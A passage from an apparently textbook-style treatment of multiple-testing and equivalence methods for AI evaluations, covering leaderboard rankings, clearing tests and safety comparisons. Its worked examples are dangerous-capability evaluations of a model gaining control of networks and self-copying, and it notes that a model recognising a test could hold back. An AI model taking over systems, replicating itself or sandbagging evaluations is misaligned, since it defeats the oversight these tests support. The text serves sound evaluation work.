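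1. For each pair of models j, compute the difference in average score d_j, its standard error s_j, and the statistic |d_j|/s_j.
2. Draw n questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the models' results on each question together.
3. Compute each difference again on the drawn questions, call it d_j*, and centre it by subtracting the original difference. The centred statistic is |d_j* − d_j|/s_j.
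4. Record the largest centred statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.
6. Reject every null whose original statistic exceeds the cut-off.
7. Drop the rejected nulls, compute a new cut-off from the maximum over the remaining ones, and test again. Stop when a round rejects nothing.

Steps 1 to 6 alone make up the single-step max-T procedure, and step 7 adds power.

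Drawing whole questions preserves the dependence. If two models tend to miss the same questions, they also do so in every resample. The evaluator should draw whole clusters when questions come in clusters, and whole runs when an agent's run has several stages.

Centring subtracts the observed difference from each resampled difference, leaving only chance variation. Without it, if one model truly beat another by five points, the resampled differences would scatter around five, and the real effect would inflate the cut-off used to detect it.

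*Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes the same procedure in terms of confidence intervals. Each round builds intervals that together contain all the remaining true differences with 95% confidence, and rejects the nulls whose intervals exclude zero. A variant called the multiplier bootstrap saves computing time by giving each question a random weight instead of redrawing the questions.

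Dropping the rejected nulls in step 7 does not raise the error rate, because the procedure is a special case of Goeman and Solari's sequential rejection principle. Further rejections can only lower the cut-off, since the maximum is then taken over fewer nulls. When only the true nulls remain, their largest statistic exceeds the cut-off 5% of the time. *High-Dimensional Econometrics and Regularized GMM* (2018) presents this procedure and Holm's as one step-down method with two ways of choosing the cut-off.

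The 5% is approximate, because the resamples reproduce the true variation well only if there are enough questions. Bonferroni can also depend on approximations, since it needs accurate p-values far out in the tail. In simulations from *Simultaneous inference for linear mixed model parameters* (2019), the Romano–Wolf procedure controlled its error rate in a setting with 60 groups where Bonferroni did not.

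### Shuffling labels instead

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed a permutation method in 1993. For models that answered the same questions, the method randomly shuffles the model labels on each question, recomputes all the p-values, and records the smallest. After thousands of shuffles, the adjusted p-value for the strongest result is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as that result's original p-value. The method then repeats the calculation for the remaining null hypotheses.

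Shuffling makes all the models alike, so it simulates the case where every null is true. To control errors when some nulls are false, the method needs subset pivotality, which means that the results for the true nulls have the same joint distribution whether or not the other nulls are true. The methods in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007), which extend the Romano–Wolf approach, do not need this condition.

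Shuffling model labels can produce false positives when several models are compared. Suppose X and Y are equally accurate, but X alone is right on 20% of the questions and Y alone is right on another 20%. A third model, Z, answers all of those questions correctly and agrees with X and Y on the rest. X and Y then disagree on 40% of questions, while Z disagrees with each of them on 20%. After the three labels are shuffled within each question, any two disagree on 26.7% of questions on average, so the shuffled difference between X and Y varies less than the real one. If the test uses raw differences, the procedure correctly rejects X = Z and Y = Z, then falsely rejects X = Y about 11% of the time. Dividing each shuffled difference by its own standard error largely fixes this.

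Permutation tests can be exact even with few questions, provided the models are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They do not apply to the reference battery, because its null hypotheses compare one model's rates with a threshold, so there are no model labels to shuffle.

### Adding implications

The Romano–Wolf procedure takes the maximum over all the remaining nulls, even if they cannot all be true. *Multiple Testing of General Contrasts* (Westfall and Tobias, 2007) extends a method that uses both the correlations and the implications. In each round, the evaluator considers only sets of remaining nulls that could be true together, finds the cut-off for the maximum over each set, and uses the highest of these cut-offs.

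In this invented example, four equally variable models, W, X, Y and Z, have answered many questions. The table gives the cut-off for each comparison when the procedure last tests it.

| Comparison | Difference in standard errors | Holm | Romano–Wolf | Romano–Wolf with implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z | 5.17 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| W and Y | 3.07 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| W and X | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
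| X and Z | 2.37 | 2.39 (not rejected) | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Y and Z | 2.10 | not reached | 2.21 (not rejected) | 1.96 |
| X and Y | 0.27 | not reached | 2.21 (not rejected) | 1.96 (not rejected) |

Holm's and Shaffer's procedures each find three differences. The Romano–Wolf procedure finds in its first round that W differs from each of the other three. In the second round, it takes the maximum over the three remaining comparisons and finds that X and Z differ. X = Y and Y = Z can't then both be true, so if the procedure uses this implication, it tests each equality at the ordinary critical value of 1.96 and finds a fifth difference.

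### Resampling the reference battery

The first stage of each chain always has the largest count in that chain, so a cut-off of ten successes keeps the FWER in the reference battery to at most about 4.8%. An evaluator who works out how the largest count varies arrives at this cut-off and raises four flags in a single step, whereas one who uses Bonferroni needs a cut-off of twelve and raises one.

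The closed test without redundant nulls gives the same result but relies less on the nesting. If shortcuts made the six counts independent, a cut-off of ten would produce at least one false flag about 14% of the time, while the closed test would still keep the FWER at 5%.

A basic bootstrap does worse on these numbers. In it, the evaluator redraws whole runs from each chain and records each resample's largest increase over the observed counts. The foothold count is seven above the five expected at the threshold, and about 4.5% of resamples contain an increase of seven or more, so the evaluator flags the foothold. The adjusted p-value for administrator rights is then about 0.08, so the procedure stops with one flag.

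The bootstrap loses power here because it resamples runs with a 24% foothold rate. At that rate, the count in 50 runs has a standard deviation of 3.0, compared with 2.1 at the 10% threshold. An evaluator who can calculate or simulate the counts at the threshold should do that instead.

### Tolerating more than one false flag

Resampling also helps an evaluator who can accept a few false flags. The k-FWER is the probability of making at least k false rejections. To control it, the evaluator records the k-th largest centred statistic in each resample instead of the largest. Without resampling, the evaluator can control the k-FWER by testing each of m nulls at kα/m. With k = 2, this threshold is 0.0167 for the reference battery, and the evaluator flags the foothold and administrator rights. The chance that both flags are false is at most 5%.

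Romano and Wolf used this idea in 2007 for a separate procedure that limits the share of false flags in a single report, not just the average share. As Hemerik describes it, the procedure starts with k = 1 and raises k by one as long as the number of flags is at least k/γ − 1, where γ is the highest acceptable share. With γ = 10%, it moves to k = 2 if there are at least nine flags, and then to k = 3 if there are at least nineteen. If it stops at k = 2 with fifteen flags, the k-FWER guarantee is that at most one of them is false, or 6.7%, with 95% confidence. The proof that the whole procedure limits the share holds only for large samples, but Hemerik writes that the procedure tends to be valid in practice if the k-FWER method is.

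### Eleven corrections on AI data

The simulations of pass/fail data mentioned earlier are part of a larger study for the evalstats software package, in which Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons. Arawjo also simulated continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5, again with 3 to 20 systems and 15 to 1,000 items. The pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and the correlation between systems ranged from almost none to very strong. For real data, Arawjo drew samples of 10 to 100 items from larger sets of benchmark results, all pass/fail, and compared three or five systems at a time.

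Power here is the share of repetitions in which the truly best system differs significantly from every other system. The table leaves out the uncorrected results.

| Procedure | FWER, real | Power, real | FWER, simulated pass/fail | Power, simulated pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Joint bootstrap | 1.9% | 11.0% | 2.7% | 21.7% |
| Bonferroni | 2.0% | 12.0% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
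| max-T | 4.2% | 12.7% | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Holm | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Hochberg | 2.0% | 13.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.2% | 14.3% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 3.8% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.0% | 15.1% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.1% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

On the real data, Shaffer's procedure had more power than Romano–Wolf and less than half its rate of false findings. The two had nearly the same power on simulated continuous scores (41.6% and 41.5%) and ratings (40.5% for both). On average, estimating the dependence was no better than using the implications. These averages include the smallest samples, where resampling works worst, so Romano–Wolf may have an advantage in larger ones. None of the eleven methods combined the implications with estimated dependence the way Westfall and Tobias did.

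Benjamini–Hochberg has the most power, but it controls the false discovery rate, so its low FWER in the table is no reason to rely on it for familywise control. Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical error rates throughout, as they must when every null is true. This suggests that Arawjo measured false positives only on data without real differences, where the false discovery rate equals the FWER. The results therefore don't show how well any of the procedures controls the FWER when some systems differ and others don't.

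Sample size affected Romano–Wolf much more than Shaffer. The next table gives the FWER on the real data.

| Items | Shaffer | Romano–Wolf | Westfall–Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer when a report needs p-values from a particular pairwise test, because Romano–Wolf replaces them with its own. Arawjo does not recommend Westfall–Young. Its FWER reached 6.9% on simulated pass/fail data with 50 items, and it took 528 milliseconds per analysis on continuous data, compared with 14 for Romano–Wolf and 0.1 for Shaffer.

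Because the power is equal, an evaluator could reasonably use Shaffer's procedure at every sample size. It is simpler, and its guarantee does not depend on how well a bootstrap approximates the distribution of the data.

### Why rare failures are a problem for the bootstrap

Arawjo makes an exception to the advice for larger samples. If any system in the comparison has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Romano–Wolf can produce too many false findings, so the evaluator should use Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons.

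The bootstrap can only redraw results that are already in the data. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts has a 61% chance of producing none in 50 prompts. Every resample then contains none either, so the model's rate appears to have no uncertainty. The effect is visible in Arawjo's tests of joint 95% confidence intervals on simulated pass/fail data. In the worst setting, the max-T intervals contained all the true differences in only 3.3% of repetitions, while Šidák's intervals did so in at least 92% of repetitions in every setting.

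Safety tests often measure rare behaviour, so this exception will apply to many of them. An evaluator needs about 800 prompts for a 90% chance of seeing at least five cases if the true rate is 1%, and about 8,000 if it is 0.1%. One very safe model is enough to rule out Romano–Wolf for the whole comparison, even if every other model fails often.

Arawjo's study compared systems with one another and did not cover chains of failures within a single system, so its support for Shaffer's procedure doesn't apply to the reference battery. On that battery, Shaffer's procedure gives the same two flags as Holm's.

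### Which model is best

Readers of a leaderboard often want to know only whether the model at the top is really the best. Multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) is a method that answers this question with a set of plausible winners. For each model i, the evaluator tests the null that no other model is better, using the statistic

M_i = the largest value of (x_j − x_i)/s_ij over all other models j,

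where x_i is the score of model i and s_ij is the standard error of the difference. If M_i exceeds its cut-off, at least one other model is significantly better, and model i leaves the set. The cut-off can come from the same kind of centred bootstrap as in the Romano–Wolf procedure.

The set contains the truly best model with 95% confidence. Only that model's own test can wrongly remove it, so each test needs a correction for the number of rivals but not for the number of models tested. With forty models, each test involves 39 one-sided comparisons, compared with 780 for testing every pair. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the cut-off for three rivals is 2.06. If Z has the highest score, Y is 2.10 standard errors behind and leaves the set, so Z is the only plausible winner. The Romano–Wolf procedure without implications could not separate Y from Z.

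*The Leaderboard Lottery*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies MCB with a paired bootstrap to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. Across six tasks in this data, the 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models.

Low percentages are expected on a crowded leaderboard. If 35 models are almost equally good, the one that is slightly better than the rest will come first only about 3% of the time, and a user who chooses one of the others will lose very little. The result therefore casts more doubt on claims about which model is best than on the leaderboard as a guide to good models.

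Pairwise tests give a similar picture of the top ranks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* compared the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The benchmark had too few questions to detect the gap with 80% power for four of the nine pairs of adjacent models, or six after allowing for clustering by subject. An older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had too few questions, by the same standard, for 11 of 40 pairs.

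Some leaderboards do have a clear leader. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top search system on each of its leaderboards never fell below third place in 1,000 bootstrap trials, and concludes that it was not there by luck. That check is weaker than MCB because it does not centre the results, so a model that leads by luck tends to lead in the resamples too. For example, if two models are equally good but one happens to lead by one standard error, it also leads in about 84% of resamples.

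The same luck inflates the winning score. If ten equally good models have independent errors with a standard error of one point, the highest score is on average 1.5 points too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this inflation on 14 benchmarks by drawing resamples of about N^0.9 of the N items. Every leading score needed a downward correction. On six of the benchmarks, the ten leading models were within three standard errors of one another. On two others, the leader came first in 94.3% of resamples (Tau2 Telecom, a customer-service benchmark) and 99.0% (the pooled LiveBench results), and its score needed only a small correction.

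All these results depend on what the evaluator resamples. Drawing new questions from the same subjects shows how a ranking might change on a similar exam. To see how it might change on an exam covering different subjects, the evaluator has to resample the subjects too. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini adapted the tests used to compute intervals for each model's rank so that they separate such sources of uncertainty. They found that rankings on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, vary substantially between subjects.

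## Showing that a model does not have the failures

The procedures so far decide which failures an evaluator may flag. A developer preparing a release usually wants to show that the model lacks these failures, but the absence of a flag does not show that. In the reference battery, the model kept a copy running in eight of 50 runs at the last self-copying stage (B3), and even uncorrected testing does not flag this stage. Yet that count is almost fifty times more likely if the true rate is 20% than if it is 5%.

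### Reversing the null

To clear a stage, the evaluator tests the reverse null, that the true rate is at or above 10%. Low counts are now the evidence against the null, so the p-value adds up the binomial probabilities, at a rate of exactly 10%, of the observed count k and everything below it:

p = Σ C(n, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k.

With 50 runs, the p-value is 0.005 for no successes, 0.034 for one and 0.112 for two, so the evaluator can clear a stage only if the model succeeds at most once. An uncorrected test flags the stage at ten or more successes, and two to nine successes leave it undecided.

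If the model never succeeds, the sum has a single term. The evaluator can exclude a rate of θ at 95% confidence when (1 − θ)^n is at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ).

This gives 29 runs for a rate of 10% and the 299 mentioned earlier for a rate of 1%. For small rates, n is close to 3/θ, which is known as the rule of three. The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the rate for a given number of runs without a failure. As Kaur notes, a model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, has a rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence, or about one in 174.

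A clean result provides little evidence about rates much lower than that. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on 520 prompts. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is 77%, so a clean result barely helps distinguish the two rates.

### What counts as a run

The bound assumes independent runs. A clean result is more likely to occur by luck when runs are dependent. In the earlier example of 50 takeover runs on ten all-or-nothing network layouts, a model that can succeed on 10% of layouts in general has a 35% chance of failing on all ten. The binomial calculation, which treats the 50 runs as independent, gives 0.5%. Excluding a 10% rate with 95% confidence therefore takes 29 layouts, however many runs the evaluator makes on each.

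Kaur points out a related problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts at least one response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the card does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a single response is harmful, which matters more to users.

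Testing many prompts a few times each also reveals little about any one prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled three responses per prompt and, for several models, found no failures on a large majority of prompts. Even if the three responses are independent, seeing no failures excludes only failure rates above 63% for that prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts.

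### Clearing every failure at once

A developer may want to claim that all six failures in a battery are absent. The null is then that at least one is present. The intersection–union test rejects this null only if all six clearing tests reject, each at the full 5% level. It is named for the null, which is a union of six hypotheses, and for the rejection rule, which is an intersection because all six tests must reject.

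No further correction is needed. Suppose the claim is false because the model has at least one of the failures, say full control. The evaluator makes the claim only if every test clears the model, including the test for full control. That test wrongly clears the model with probability at most 5%, so the evaluator makes the false claim with probability at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. When the evaluator is flagging failures instead, each extra test adds another way to make a false claim.

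Berger gave this proof in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a report that became a journal article in 1982. His example was upholstery fabric, which is acceptable only if it meets every standard for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The error rate is closest to 5% when one property is exactly at its limit and the others are far better than required. It is much lower when several properties are at their limits. For six independent tests with true rates exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly passing all six is at most 0.05^6, or about one in 64 million.

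Requiring every test to clear the model reduces power. If a model has none of the failures and each of six independent tests has a 90% chance of clearing it, all six do so only 0.9^6 = 53% of the time. To raise this to 90%, each test needs a power of 98.3%. With forty independent tests at 90% power, the evaluator would clear such a model 1.5% of the time.

### Implications in the clearing direction

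If the true foothold rate is below 10%, the rates of administrator rights and full control are below 10% too. Showing that the foothold rate is below 10% therefore clears the whole takeover chain, and doing the same for the server stage clears the self-copying chain. The reference battery needs two of these tests instead of six. If each has 90% power, both pass 81% of the time.

The model reaches the first stage most often, so failure at that stage is the easiest to detect and the hardest to rule out. A model that often gains a foothold but never gets further cannot pass the first-stage test, even though it lacks the more serious failures.

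The table shows three ways to test against the 10% threshold at the 5% significance level, assuming that the true rate is 1% at every stage tested and that each test uses separate runs.

| Successes allowed | Runs per test | One test passes | Six tests pass | Two tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 75% | 17% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 92% | 62% | 85% |
| 2 | 61 | 98% | 87% | 95% |

Requiring zero successes takes the fewest runs, but a single unlucky success then fails the test. Allowing one or two is usually worth the extra runs. An evaluator who planned six separate batches of 50 runs can also use all 300 on the two opening stages. If one of those stages has a true success rate of 5%, this raises the chance of clearing it from 28% to 66%.

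When the stages share their runs, as in the reference battery, the implication does not increase power, because all six tests pass whenever the two opening tests do. The evaluator should still run all six. Including the other four does not reduce power if the implication holds, and if a shortcut lets the model skip the foothold, the test for full control can still block a false claim.

### Clearing some failures and not others

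A correction is necessary when a report may clear a model of some failures and leave others open, because each clearance is a separate claim that can be wrong. If a failure's true rate is exactly 10%, a clearing test with 50 runs wrongly passes the model about 3.4% of the time. If all six failures are present at that rate and the tests are independent, the evaluator wrongly clears the model of at least one failure 19% of the time.

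Holm's procedure and closed testing work the same way with clearing p-values as with flagging p-values. Testing in order also works, but each chain now starts with its last stage, which is the easiest to clear. The table shows results for an invented second model on the reference battery. The two chains again share the 5%.

| Test | Successes in 50 runs | Clearing p-value | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
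| B3 Copy kept running | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.025 | clear |
| B2 Copy made | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.025 | clear |
| B1 Server | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.025 | clear |
| A3 Full control | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.025 | clear |
| A2 Administrator rights | 1 | 0.0338 | 0.025, then 0.05 | clear |
| A1 Foothold | 4 | 0.4312 | 0.05 | – |

The evaluator can claim that five of the six failures are absent, with a familywise error rate of at most 5%, but can't claim that all six are. The test for administrator rights passes only because it can use the self-copying chain's share of the 5% significance level, which that chain has released.

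### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Sometimes there is no natural threshold, and the developer wants to show that a change has not made a model less safe. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least a chosen margin. In an equivalence test, it is that the two versions differ by at least that margin in either direction.

The usual equivalence procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test's null hypothesis is that the difference is at or above the margin, the other's is that it is at or below minus the margin, and both must be rejected. This makes TOST an intersection–union test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. Hemerik gives another reason: the difference cannot lie beyond both margins, so at most one of the nulls can be true. With each test at 5%, TOST amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval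 for the difference lies inside the margins.

Finding no significant harm is a much weaker standard than passing a non-inferiority test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives the example of an upgrade that is truly 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. A developer who releases the upgrade unless the harm is significantly above the tolerance will release it 56% of the time, while one who requires a non-inferiority test will release it 0.08% of the time. Correcting the harm test for multiple testing weakens the standard further, and with a Bonferroni correction for six tests the upgrade is released 81% of the time.

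The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the data, because any result passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, and rightly describes these margins as effects it can exclude, not as proof of equivalence. For studies of whether AI helps people do harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests with margins fixed in advance instead of statements that there was "no significant difference".

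Practice is some way from this, at least for claims about accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also calculates how many questions such a claim needs. If the two models disagree on a share d of the questions and the margin is m, the formula is

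n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d/m².

For a typical disagreement of 14% on the MMLU benchmark and a margin of two points, the formula gives 2,164 questions. That is too few for the stated 80% power, because the formula gives each one-sided test 80% power but equivalence requires both to pass. When the models are truly equal, each test fails 20% of the time and the two never fail together, so both pass only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power overall and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions.

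A model can get worse over a series of updates even if each update passes a comparison with the version before it. If each of five updates is allowed to be up to three points worse than the previous version, the last can be 15 points worse than the original. Comparing every update with the same reference model avoids this.

### Safety evaluations that used a margin

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, software that organises its calls and tools. Six models took four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of requests. They answered each item directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. Gringras preregistered an equivalence margin of two percentage points.

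| Scaffold | Change in pooled safety score | Interval | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reasoning with simple tools) | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 (90%) | yes |
| Multi-agent (a critic reviews the answer) | −0.8 | −1.37 to −0.28 (90%) | yes |
| Map-reduce (the task is split into parts) | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | no |

Both scaffolds found equivalent also lowered the score significantly after Holm's correction (p = 0.017). These results are consistent because a difference can be real and still smaller than the equivalence margin.

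The pooled result does not show equivalence on each benchmark. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test, three of them with ReAct. All 12 would have to pass to support the claim that no scaffold changes the score on any benchmark by two points or more. The effect also differed between models. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. Opposite changes cancel in the average, so a developer using one of these models can't rely on the pooled result.

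*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a non-inferiority test on a change meant to save computing time. Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each word. Running even fewer speeds up the model but can weaken its refusals. SafeStart runs the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer afterwards.

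The team decided how to analyze the results before generating any answers to the 889 new harmful requests, each of which came with an instruction not to refuse. The margin allowed a rise of up to three points in the share of requests that the model answered. On the three models tested, simply running fewer experts raised this share by 5.8 to 21.4 points. With SafeStart the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points, and two of the three models passed at the 5% level. The third model failed because, although its estimated rise was also below three points, the data could not exclude a rise above three.

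Three percentage points is about the smallest margin this measurement can support, because the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points when Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models on the same prompts in a different order. Testing for three failures separately, each at the 5% level, leaves a chance of up to 15% of wrongly clearing the model of at least one.

The 5% level is a convention. The European Food Safety Authority's equivalence test for pesticides allows up to a 20% chance of classing a harmful product as low-risk, an error called "false trust", according to *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026).

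### What a clearing test cannot cover

A clearing test bounds the failure rate only in the situations that the evaluator sampled. A model that is harmless on every kind of prompt in the test can still be harmful on a kind that the test left out. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks.

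*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common argument in which a developer infers that an updated model is safe because it matches the benchmark scores of versions already in use. This inference is limited by what the benchmarks cover. Question format also affects scores. In the study by Gringras, presenting the same safety items as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice raised scores by about 5 to 20 points, although part of that gap may come from the different scoring methods. A finding that two models score within two points of each other therefore applies only to the format tested.

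Weak elicitation, meaning prompts or tools that fail to bring out what the model can do, lowers every measured rate. Suppose the test produces only half of the successes that a determined attacker would get. To exclude a true rate of 10%, the evaluator must then exclude a measured rate of 5%, which takes 59 clean runs instead of 29.

The evaluator can estimate this loss with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. The evaluator also needs to know how often the same procedure gets a harmful result from an acceptable model. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. The campaign is then nine times as likely to find nothing with the acceptable model as with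 the dangerous one. If it succeeds 85% of the time against the acceptable model, it is only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing. A campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial if an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply, because the prompts are not independent tests.

If a model recognises the test and holds back, its failure rate under testing can be zero however often it fails in use. More runs tighten the bound only on the rate under testing. A positive control that doesn't hold back gives false reassurance, because the procedure detects the ability more often in the control than it would in the model under test.

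## Whether to correct, and which tests belong together

Correcting for multiple tests prevents false alarms but lets more real failures go undetected. For an evaluator looking for hazards before a release, a missed hazard may be much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator tests a model for 50 hazards, and one that is present lies 2.5 standard errors above its threshold. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects it 80% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.1%, and the test detects the hazard only 28% of the time.

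### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that analysts should not correct for multiple testing. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), which covers both sides of the debate, calls his the clearest objection. Rothman thought that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", which treats chance as the first explanation for anything observed, whereas research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He therefore expected uncorrected tests to cause fewer errors in interpreting real observations, and thought scientists should accept some false leads rather than miss important findings.

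Whether uncorrected tests lead to fewer errors depends on how many hazards are real. The table gives the average number of errors across the 50 tests, assuming that each real hazard lies 2.5 standard errors above its threshold and each absent one lies exactly at its threshold, where false flags are most likely.

| Real hazards | Misses, uncorrected | False flags, uncorrected | Misses, Bonferroni | False flags, Bonferroni |
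|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.45 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 4.9 | 1.25 | 18.1 | 0.03 |

If a miss and a false flag count equally, uncorrected testing makes fewer errors than corrected testing when at least five of the 50 hazards are real. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, uncorrected testing does better even when only one hazard is real. Most absent hazards will also be well below their thresholds, which makes false flags rarer than in the table.

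"What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments", a 1998 article in the *British Medical Journal*, makes the related complaint that Bonferroni concerns only the hypothesis that every null is true, which researchers rarely care about. Frane, in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods*, replies that this describes a single joint test. Bonferroni controls the familywise error rate even when only some nulls are true, so it supports a separate statement about each hazard. It also limits the average number of false rejections to 0.05, which is stricter than controlling the familywise error rate at that level.

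Others think researchers correct too little. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) describes correction procedures as underused in medical research and recommends them to protect against wrong conclusions.

False alarms also cause problems that Rothman plays down. Someone has to read the transcripts behind each flag, rerun the test and perhaps delay a release, which takes time away from the real hazards. This burden grows with the number of tests. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* gives the example of a brain scan with about 16,000 small regions, where wrongly marking one or two as active would probably do no harm. But if the brain did not respond at all, testing each region at 5% would produce about 800 false positives. So even someone who finds familywise control too strict needs some limit on false alarms.

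### Screening first and confirming on fresh runs

An evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by testing in two stages. The first stage screens all the hazards at a lenient level and produces a list of leads. The second stage tests only those leads, on fresh runs, with a correction for the number of leads.

In the example with five real hazards out of 50, screening at the 5% level flags about four real hazards and two absent ones. The evaluator then does four times as many runs for each of these six, which moves a real hazard from 2.5 to 5 standard errors above its threshold. At that distance, a test with a Bonferroni correction for six tests detects a real hazard more than 99% of the time. The table compares this design with a single round of testing that uses the same total number of runs. In the table, one batch is the number of runs that puts a real hazard 2.5 standard errors above its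 threshold.

| Design | Batches of runs, on average | Chance of confirming a real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One round, Bonferroni for 50 | 50 | 28% |
| One round, Bonferroni for 50 | 75 | 49% |
| Screen at 5%, then confirm | 75 | 80% |
| One round, Bonferroni for 50 | 105 | 70% |
| Screen at 20%, then confirm | 105 | 94% |

All five designs keep the familywise error rate of the confirmed findings at 5% or below. The two-stage designs do better because they don't use extra runs on hazards that show no sign of being present. Their main weakness is that the second stage can't recover a hazard the screen misses, which is a reason to screen leniently.

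The second stage has to use fresh runs because the screen selects results that passed by chance. Suppose all 50 hazards are absent and the tests are independent. An evaluator who screens at 5% and then reuses the same data, with a Bonferroni correction for only the surviving tests, will falsely confirm at least one hazard about 72% of the time.

### Side effects in drug trials

Drug trials face the same problem with side effects, because a trial may record dozens of kinds and nobody knows beforehand which ones the drug causes. ICH E9, the 1998 international guideline on statistics in drug trials, accepts using p-values to flag side effects that deserve attention. It says that corrections are appropriate when analysts run formal tests, but that missing a real side effect is usually the greater concern.

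Mehrotra and Heyse proposed a compromise in 2004, in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*. Their method, the double FDR, groups side effects by body system and applies BH at two levels.

1. Take the smallest p-value in each body system.
2. Apply BH to these values, one for each body system.
3. Apply BH separately to all the side effects within each body system.
4. Flag a side effect only if its body system passes step 2 and the side effect itself passes step 3.

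Their example is a vaccine trial that recorded 40 kinds of side effect, in eight body systems, among 280 toddlers. Four had p-values below 0.05: irritability (0.003), rash (0.021), diarrhoea (0.029) and a measles-like rash (0.039). Ordinary BH across all 40 gives irritability an adjusted p-value of 0.12, so it flags nothing even at 10%. The double FDR gives irritability's body system an adjusted p-value of 0.024, and gives irritability 0.009 among the three side effects in that system. At 5%, it flags only irritability.

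Large groups pass the first step more easily, because the smallest of eleven p-values is often low by chance. Mehrotra and Adewale therefore revised the method in 2012 to adjust the p-values within each body system before taking the smallest. Under this version, the body system that includes irritability has an adjusted value of 0.072, which passes at 10% but not at 5%.

An AI evaluator could group tests by hazard category instead of body system. As with trees of hazards, grouping helps most if real failures cluster in a few categories.

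### Which tests form a family

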